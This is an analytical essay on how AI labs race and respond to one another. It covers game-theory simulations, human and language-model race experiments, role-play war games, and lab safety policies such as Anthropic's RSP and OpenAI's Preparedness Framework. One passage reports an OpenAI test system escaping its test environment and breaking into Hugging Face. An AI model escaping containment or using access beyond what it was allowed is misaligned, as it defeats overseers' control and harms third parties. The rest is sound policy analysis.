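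That conclusion depends on the assumption that each lab's systems cause a third of the danger. If only the most advanced systems were dangerous, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one lab's restraint would help only by slowing the other two. With both rivals at 35%, the risk would be about 71%, barely below its starting level.

The payoff column, which also follows from the formulas, shows how much a lab loses through restraint. A lab that almost stops gives up nearly all its chance of the prize and loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while each rival's expected payoff more than doubles. A lab that cuts its research from 50% to 10% loses only about 2%, because everyone's better chance of survival nearly makes up for its worse chance of winning. In this model, even a selfish lab acting alone gives up little for the first seven points of risk reduction. The payoffs leave out current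 revenue and the reactions of investors, so a real lab's loss could be quite different.

Shrinking the prize can reduce the risk more than one lab's near-total restraint. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs would spend only 8.4% on research and the risk would be 49%. A binding promise to share extraordinary profits would help shrink the prize.

### When rivals speed up instead

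When one of *N* labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if Π/*B*, the ratio of the prize to the value of a lab's business, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. This threshold is zero with two labs, so the rival always slows down. With three labs it is 3, which is also the ratio in Gan's baseline, so a very small slowdown there produces no response, though larger ones do make rivals slow down. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five.

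When one lab drops back, the others become more likely to win, which affects their incentive to speed up in two opposite ways. A lab that was one of many with a small chance of winning is now closer to an even chance, where a little extra speed changes its odds the most. But it also expects to be richer, so the same improvement in its odds is worth proportionally less to it.

Suppose there are four labs, and one slows down enough to raise each rival's chance of winning from 25% to 30%. If the prize is worth three times as much as a lab's existing business, the value of a one-month head start rises from 2.41% to 2.49% of a rival's expected payoff, so the rival speeds up. If the prize is worth twelve times as much, that value falls from 4.22% to 4.11%, and the rival slows down.

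The University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy (2026) summarizes a more hopeful one-shot commitment result. The two results seem to differ because of their assumptions about whose systems can cause a catastrophe. If only the winner's can, a competitor's caution makes losing safer. In Gan's model, every lab's systems are dangerous whether or not it wins the prize. One lab's caution improves everyone's chance of survival, but it doesn't change how much risk a rival adds by speeding up, or how that risk compares with the reward. Which assumption fits AI better depends partly on whether a lab that comes second could still lose control of its systems.

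### Publication, safety spending and the White House accord

In the model, open publication of capability research works as well as a common rule if every lab publishes its findings immediately. The labs then advance together, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each lab's research brings forward everyone's arrival and raises everyone's risk in the same proportion. Each lab's hurdle therefore falls to *r*, and research drops to 0.06%, as it does under the common rule.

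Actual releases fall well short of this. A delay before publication gives the publishing lab a head start, and any research it keeps private gives labs a reason to race again. Foreign labs can also read what domestic labs publish, which Gan leaves out.

The AI Futures Project reasons similarly in proposing that labs devote a minimum share of their computing power, such as 25%, to safety and publish the results. A lab that secretly used that share for capability research would bear all the downsides but share the benefits with its competitors.

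Mandatory safety spending lowers the risk much less without a common rule on speed. If every lab must spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The risk falls from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but labs again speed up and it falls only to 66%. In both cases, labs have less reason to wait because, with the extra safety, another month of delay removes less danger.

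Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing." The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it leaves the racing hurdle unchanged and doesn't slow the race. Audits could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work, within the limits just described.

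This result follows almost directly from the set-up, because audits in the simulation don't affect a lab's choice of speed. In practice, an auditor might well slow a lab down by persuading it that its next model was more dangerous than it had thought. The simulation also doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail in the model. If all labs promised to keep to 0.06%, another month of waiting would add only 0.25% in safety, far below each lab's racing hurdle of 8.3%, so they would all speed up again.

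### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the simulation. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project, which gave them only "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set κ so that this would be their best choice. The simulation therefore shows how strong a commercial contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed despite that much danger, but it can't show that such a contest is why real labs race.

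The explanation changes considerably when the risk is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed, again choosing κ so that labs spend half their computing power on research.

| Risk at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Racing hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
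| Removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

In the 25% case, a common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 in the 75% case, and on average the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the contest does. The contest needed to explain the race is also very weak. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.1 in the fitted model, compared with 2.5 in the 75% case. If a year's lead is worth more than that, labs that put the risk at 25% should be racing even harder than Gan assumes. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past a 50% research share, so no contest is needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, though these estimates aren't specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

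The results also depend on how much protection safety research provides. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. The length of the takeoff matters too. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50% the labs' best choice. With κ kept at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months spend the maximum of 95% on research.

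No lab in the simulation starts ahead, and none learns from another's work. If rivals copy the leader's methods, the leader's restraint might slow them more than the 27% result suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower country six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. The 81% figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so it is not independent evidence of how much followers copy.

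Labs may do best to race through the early stages and slow sharply near the end, but the simulation excludes this strategy by keeping research shares constant. Three-quarters of the hazard in an 18-month race comes in roughly the last three months. The AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in the takeoff for this reason, and because stronger models could help with safety research by then. A rule that slows labs mainly near the end might achieve much of the common rule's safety in far less than 69 months.

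Because each lab's share is constant, labs also can't respond to one another. A rival can't match a slowdown for three months to see whether it lasts, and the restrained lab can't return to full speed if its rivals take advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, such responses help sustain a safe pace. The 27% therefore measures what one lab achieves by slowing down permanently and unconditionally, rather than by offering to slow down as long as others do.

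## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

A lab that offers to slow down as long as its rivals do relies on its rivals' leaders to notice the offer and match it. Game theory can show when matching would benefit them, but people don't always act in their own interest. Researchers have therefore put volunteers, and more recently language models, into small simulated races and recorded how they respond to a rival's moves.

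### An AI race for a £2 prize

The experiment closest to the theory is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Each played a company racing against one anonymous rival.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did.

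| Points for the player | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner, unlike a player who finished behind, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group of players. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in three rounds out of nine faced a 20% risk.

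From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the cap was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Playing Unsafe this often was expensive at the 90% cap, where two players who always play Unsafe can expect to earn 14p each, compared with £1.18 each for two who always play Safe.

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be safer with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The group with the 10% cap played Unsafe significantly more than the other two, but the researchers added this group later. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap, so some of the difference might come from who took part, although nationality did not significantly predict Unsafe play.

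### Copying restraint and copying haste

Players tended to do what their rival had just done. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

This number measures how much players copied Safe moves as well as Unsafe ones. Players could choose between only two moves, so a player who was more likely to play Unsafe after a rival's Unsafe move was also more likely to play Safe after a Safe one. To find out which kind of copying was stronger, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that could not see its rivals' moves.

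The size of the response is uncertain. A preregistered analysis by Domingos and Han accounts for some pairs of players being more reckless than others throughout the race. It implies that when the players are level, an Unsafe move by the rival would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to only about 57% if the player's own last move was Safe, and to about 64% if it was Unsafe. The smaller effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But some pairs may be reckless because the players have copied each other since the first round, in which case the analysis removes part of the effect it is meant to measure.

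Neither analysis can show that one player's move caused the other's, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far. A programmed rival that switched between Safe and Unsafe at random would give a cleaner test.

Still, the results suggest that people in a race respond to what their rivals do. They apply most directly to rivals who are well informed about each other, because the screen showed each player the rival's move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Labs usually know far less about one another.

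The experiment can't show how a company's board would behave with billions of dollars at stake. A board answers to investors, may deliberate for weeks, and can lose its best researchers to the rival it is waiting for. Also, a reckless winner in the experiment could lose only its own points, so nobody had to decide whether to hold back to prevent a catastrophe that would hurt both competitors.

### Do followers take more risks than leaders?

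The experiment's title refers to what players did when they were behind. Domingos and Han graph how often players chose Unsafe at each position in the race, but don't list the percentages. The graph shows that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

Their regressions support this clearly in only one situation. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about 26%, and even this result loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. When both had just played Unsafe, the same coefficients imply that each extra step of lead raised the odds by about 23%, possibly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who habitually play Unsafe.

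Economists had already used laboratory patent races to study how leaders and followers behave. *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that leaders invest more than followers and that both invest more when the race is closer. Participants chose how much to invest at each stage. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support.

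*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports experiments on races with no fixed end and several prizes. Participants invested most when the race was close, and in most races one side eventually took a lasting lead.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, ran races in which each player chose no effort, low effort or high effort in every period. If both made some effort, each also gained a little knowledge from the other. In theory, tied players should both choose high effort, but once one is at least two points ahead, the follower should give up and the leader should slow to low effort. Real players also made the most effort when tied, less when leading and the least when following, but the differences were less sharp than the theory predicts.

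Like the patent-race models, these experiments leave out any danger of a catastrophe, so they can't test the theory of conditional restraint.

The findings that followers make less effort and that they take more risks can both be true. Effort in a patent race costs money that the loser doesn't get back, so a player who is far behind has good reason to stop. An Unsafe move in the AI race experiment earns more points immediately and has no downside unless the player goes on to win or tie. A lab that is behind may face either situation, depending on whether spending more or testing less is the easier way to catch up.

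Evenly matched rivals may also find it hard to maintain restraint near the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely than others to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

### Four strategies and a predicted switch

Unsafe play wins any single round of the AI race experiment, but the best strategy for the whole race depends on the cap and on what the rival does. Domingos and Han compare four simple strategies:

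- Always Safe plays Safe in every round.
- Always Unsafe plays Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe, then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, then copies the rival's last move.

Always Safe does badly because it is easy to beat. A rival using Conditionally Antisocial Safe plays Unsafe once, gets half a step ahead and then plays Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race with a 90% cap, that single Unsafe move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the rival scores about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if it also always played Safe.

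Conditionally Safe is harder to exploit. Against Always Unsafe, it loses half a step in the first round and then keeps pace, so it finishes just behind and misses the prize, but it can't suffer a setback. The cap determines whether this is better than playing Unsafe from the start. The table gives the expected points against Always Unsafe.

| Cap on setback risk | Always Unsafe | Conditionally Safe |
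|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| 60% | 27.2 | 16.6 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 16.6 |

To predict which strategies would become common, the researchers simulated a population of players who tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally switch at random. With a 10% cap, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy. With a 60% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe is the most common, because one Unsafe move is enough to beat a player who always plays Safe, and playing Unsafe in every round adds needless risk. Players still choose Unsafe about as often, because two players who both start with Unsafe and copy each other never stop. With a 90% cap, Conditionally Safe is the most common, and two players who use it never play Unsafe.

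*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports predicted rates of Unsafe play of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% for the three caps. Real players showed no such sharp drop. Domingos and Han can bring the simulation much closer to people's behaviour, but only by making simulated players switch strategies at random more often and copy better ones much less reliably. The predicted safety at the 90% cap also depends on the rule that losers face no danger. That rule would not hold in a race where the winner's mistake could kill everyone, including a player who finished half a step behind.

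### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, with each model playing both companies. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models chose it most often, at 73% to 83%.

For five of the models, they also give the rates over whole races at each cap:

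| Share of moves that were Unsafe | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from round 2 | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became safer as the cap rose, but far more gradually than predicted. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a clean switch, playing Unsafe in almost every round with a 10% cap and in almost none with a 90% cap. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it was already playing Safe at 60%, where the simulation predicts almost constant Unsafe play.

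People varied much more than any one model did. The researchers used a clustering program to sort each player's first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Even a model with an average close to people's could be following different rules. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its choices, compared with 48% for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.

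Instructions that described a company's executive as a risk-taker, rather than as very cautious, raised the rate of Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how often they played Unsafe.

In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano showed some sign of taking more risks when it was behind. With no description of the executive, it played Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described a risk-taker, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Adding companies had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 83% and 87%. Changing the number of companies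 also changed the payoffs, so these figures can't settle theorists' disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly in only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. Larger models would probably do better. But the models differ so much from people and from one another that races between them are a poor substitute for experiments with people, and an even poorer substitute for studying the decisions of real labs.

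### Role-played races between companies and governments

Role-playing games are less controlled but include much more of the real situation, such as secrecy, treaties and governments. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, all trying to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some of their own choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with the help of dice.

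When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often left their own safety work until the end or tried to get governments to share its cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the risks and some worked in the field.

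Games often went better when players paused development before reaching AGI, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call perhaps less realistic. But the facilitators designed the game, decided how well its outcomes went and wrote the study, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also deliberately built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the races are partly a product of the rules. The refusals to wait are better evidence about the players, though deploying a dangerous system in a game harms nobody and players lose no real money by waiting. Four of the groups that played were made up of AI company staff, but the study doesn't report their choices separately.

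A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity tried to cheat. Cheating was harder if the players had put more effort into verification. The designers wrote that rule, so players can learn from the game why verification matters, but the game can't test how well it would work.

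## How labs have responded to one another since 2022

Since late 2022, AI labs have had many chances to react when a rival sped up or held back. Sometimes the dates and executives' statements at the time make it fairly clear that one lab was reacting to another. More often, two labs did similar things a few months apart, and the second might have done the same without the first.

### Speed answered with speed

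OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT's model, and had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had let only a limited number of people try it. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, despite what should have been a head start of years. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and began opening it to the public on 21 March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups.

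Google announced its chatbot Bard 68 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was almost certainly reacting to ChatGPT. Google already had the technology, and 68 days is very little time to develop a large model from nothing, so copying can't explain the timing. Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, openly wanted a reaction. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance." The first thing to change was the date of a release. A lab can move up the release of a finished product within weeks, while a change in the pace of its research takes longer and is much harder for outsiders to see.

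In January 2025, leading labs reacted to a competitor that was behind them. On the 20th, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would bring some releases forward. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

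OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, eleven days after R1. It had said in December that it planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to R1. Altman's post is good evidence that R1 made him want to go faster, but it doesn't show which releases came earlier as a result, or by how much.

A lab can also save time by testing less. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions 2025 reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Competition is the obvious explanation, but automation could also have made the reviews faster without making them worse. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and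 that it had built automated tests to keep up. Confidently attributing the shorter reviews to competition would require evidence that they got shorter when a rival was about to release something, and only the labs have the records to check that.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two labs have put in writing how their safeguards could change with their rivals' conduct. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability in areas such as biology and hacking. A system that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

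A section on "marginal risk" then considers a rival that develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own safeguards in that area, but only if:

- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim.

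Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the sentence in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's release. OpenAI's conditions answer part of that criticism, because they require its safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on some scale and a careless rival's scored 30, OpenAI could go down to 31 but no further, and so could any other lab with the same clause. This would prevent the labs from undercutting one another until no safeguards were left, but one careless developer could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

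Relaxing safeguards could break the condition about overall risk, depending on where the danger comes from. If the danger depends only on the least careful firm, as in Polborn's model, the others can relax their safeguards without adding much risk. If every lab's systems are dangerous, as in Gan's simulation, each lab that relaxes its safeguards adds to the risk, and the condition should prevent it from doing so. OpenAI would have to make that judgment about itself while under pressure to keep up.

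In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment.

The July 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company loosened its promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen," so Anthropic was acting on what it thought rivals were likely to do.

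Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. An appendix adds three promises that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
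| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research that roughly doubles the rate of AI progress.

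The first promise commits Anthropic to roughly the longest delay a leader can deliver when its rivals' speed is fixed, which is the length of its lead. The second is conditional cooperation, like the strategy in the race experiment that starts with a safe move and then copies the rival. Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and couldn't say that every competitor had contained the risk. Given how close the top labs were in 2026, that may be the most likely case. Anthropic does write in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

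Accounts differ on how big a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving a personal view from inside Anthropic, says the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the revision as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Both can be right, because a company that drops a commitment has abandoned it even if its policy allowed for that. Many readers had evidently not noticed the policy's warning.

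Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the change. It wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It also expected that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible."

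If Anthropic and OpenAI follow these policies, the labs' safeguards are strategic complements. The policies allow both companies to do less if a rival is careless, and require Anthropic to do more if all its rivals are careful. Other labs therefore have good reason to think that their own conduct will affect what Anthropic and OpenAI do. But both policies are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them.

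### Caution, matched and unmatched

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and, by its own later account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This was the earliest case of restraint, and it drew little notice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and publicly available ones had shrunk.

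Anthropic may have delayed the chatbot race by some months, since an earlier release might have provoked Google sooner. Rivals couldn't match restraint they didn't know about, so the episode doesn't show how they would respond to a visible slowdown. It does show that one lab's restraint may not hold back the others, because a competitor that had promised nothing ended the delay.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework 90 days later, on 18 December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success for the race to the top and says that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months," although Google DeepMind took eight months.

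The order of events fits Anthropic's account, but governments were also pressing labs to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to do so before the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks. Anthropic may have influenced its rivals mainly by giving governments a model of what to ask for.

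Under later laws, California, New York and the European Union expect frontier developers to have such frameworks, and GovAI says the voluntary ones served as a foundation for those rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Once the law requires a document, its existence is no longer evidence that one lab is imitating another, though it could still be evidence that voluntary practices can turn into a common rule.

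The practice of having a framework spread most clearly. Anthropic reports that some companies also built filters against bioweapons requests similar to its own, a more substantial imitation. But Anthropic's original promise to pause regardless of what rivals did lasted less than two and a half years. OpenAI's clause on rivals also came ten months before Anthropic's appendix on competitors. The timing may be a coincidence, but Anthropic offers the same sort of evidence for the spread of frameworks, and here the commitment that spread was a weaker one.

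In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way that good practices might spread. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" become "much more interested in X."

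Amodei's account is believable. Good researchers are scarce, and a company that hears the same reason from several people it failed to hire learns that it is losing candidates because it lacks a particular practice. But Amodei doesn't name a practice, a company or a date, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. He is also more likely to hear about the times it worked, and the account reflects well on the company he runs. Comparing rivals' records of why candidates turned them down with the dates they changed their policies would provide much better evidence.

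Recruits' reasons for choosing a lab can also push its rivals to move faster. If a recruit told rivals that they chose Anthropic for its computing power or its lead in coding, those rivals would have a reason to hurry.

### Mythos and the August pause

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected technology and security companies because the model was so good at hacking. According to *Scoop: OpenAI plans staggered rollout of new model over cybersecurity risk*, OpenAI was "following suit" with an invitation-only pilot programme for its more capable models. This is the best candidate for a case of one lab directly and quickly matching another's caution.

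OpenAI also had its own reasons to restrict release. A company whose model helps criminals break into hospitals can expect lawsuits and attention from regulators whatever its rivals do. A lab also gives up much less by restricting a release than by slowing research, since it can keep training and charge selected customers in the meantime. Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted about two months and gave defenders time to fix their software, but by announcing the restricted model, Anthropic had also let every competitor know that such a model was possible. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks expected a similar one to be available within weeks or months.

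OpenAI went further that summer. In July, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype with their usual restrictions switched off when the system escaped its test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on another model, Astra, which seemed to have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

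OpenAI, acting alone, briefly paused some of its development over safety, which Fortune (2026) reported it had never done before. Less than three weeks earlier, Axios had described a consensus among AI's builders that no lab could risk slowing down alone. One reason for the pause was that its own framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI did not have all of them ready. A written commitment seems to have slowed a lab during a close race, six months after Anthropic had decided it could no longer make so firm a promise.

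Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause, arguing that its guardrails already prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the same period, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that companies should spread superintelligent AI as widely as possible. PYMNTS presented the essay as nearly the opposite of OpenAI's position, but Zuckerberg was mainly arguing about who should have the technology, and his argument did not depend on OpenAI having slowed down.

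The pause was also too short to reveal much about rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI began rolling out the model, as GPT-6 Astra, in early September, about four weeks after it had slowed the work. A competitor that needed a month to notice the pause, decide how to respond and change its training schedule would have had almost no pause left to match. The four biggest labs that Berkowitz describes did not endorse a slower pace together until September.

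### How much followers learn from the leader

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so easily that a leading lab that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of them. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1 came out in September 2024.

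Some of the copying has been covert. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic calls this distillation on an industrial scale.

Knowledge almost certainly moves from leaders to followers, but it is harder to say how much time this saves them. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. It was already working on closely related ideas, so it may mainly have learned from o1 which of its projects to back. That could have saved it a few months or a year, depending on what it would otherwise have tried.

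Arbel and Tokson also point out that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identifies itself as ChatGPT and reproduces GPT-4's jokes. This is consistent with deliberate distillation, but the model could also have picked up these habits from the large amount of ChatGPT text that people have posted online. The 16 million exchanges are better evidence of intent. To find out what DeepSeek and the others gained from them, a researcher would need to compare the same model trained with and without the exchanges.

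The best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, even though the Chinese developers spend much less on computing. Many people take this as a sign of leakage, but followers also benefit from progress in the field as a whole. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a tenth each year. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then stay within a year of it using widely known methods. On those assumptions, only the amount by which the gap is shorter than a year needs a special explanation, such as copying from the leader or unusual skill. The gap is also wider on private tests, so some of the apparent catching up may be superficial.

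Some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute this to factories, capital and unwritten know-how. Frontier AI also depends partly on these. They say America's lead before o1 rested mostly on chips, data and money, and that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate for themselves. A lab that gets ahead through a new method therefore gives more away to its rivals than one that gets ahead by building a larger data centre.

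Outsiders can distil a model only if they can use it, so a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview slows this kind of copying even if the leading lab keeps training at full speed.

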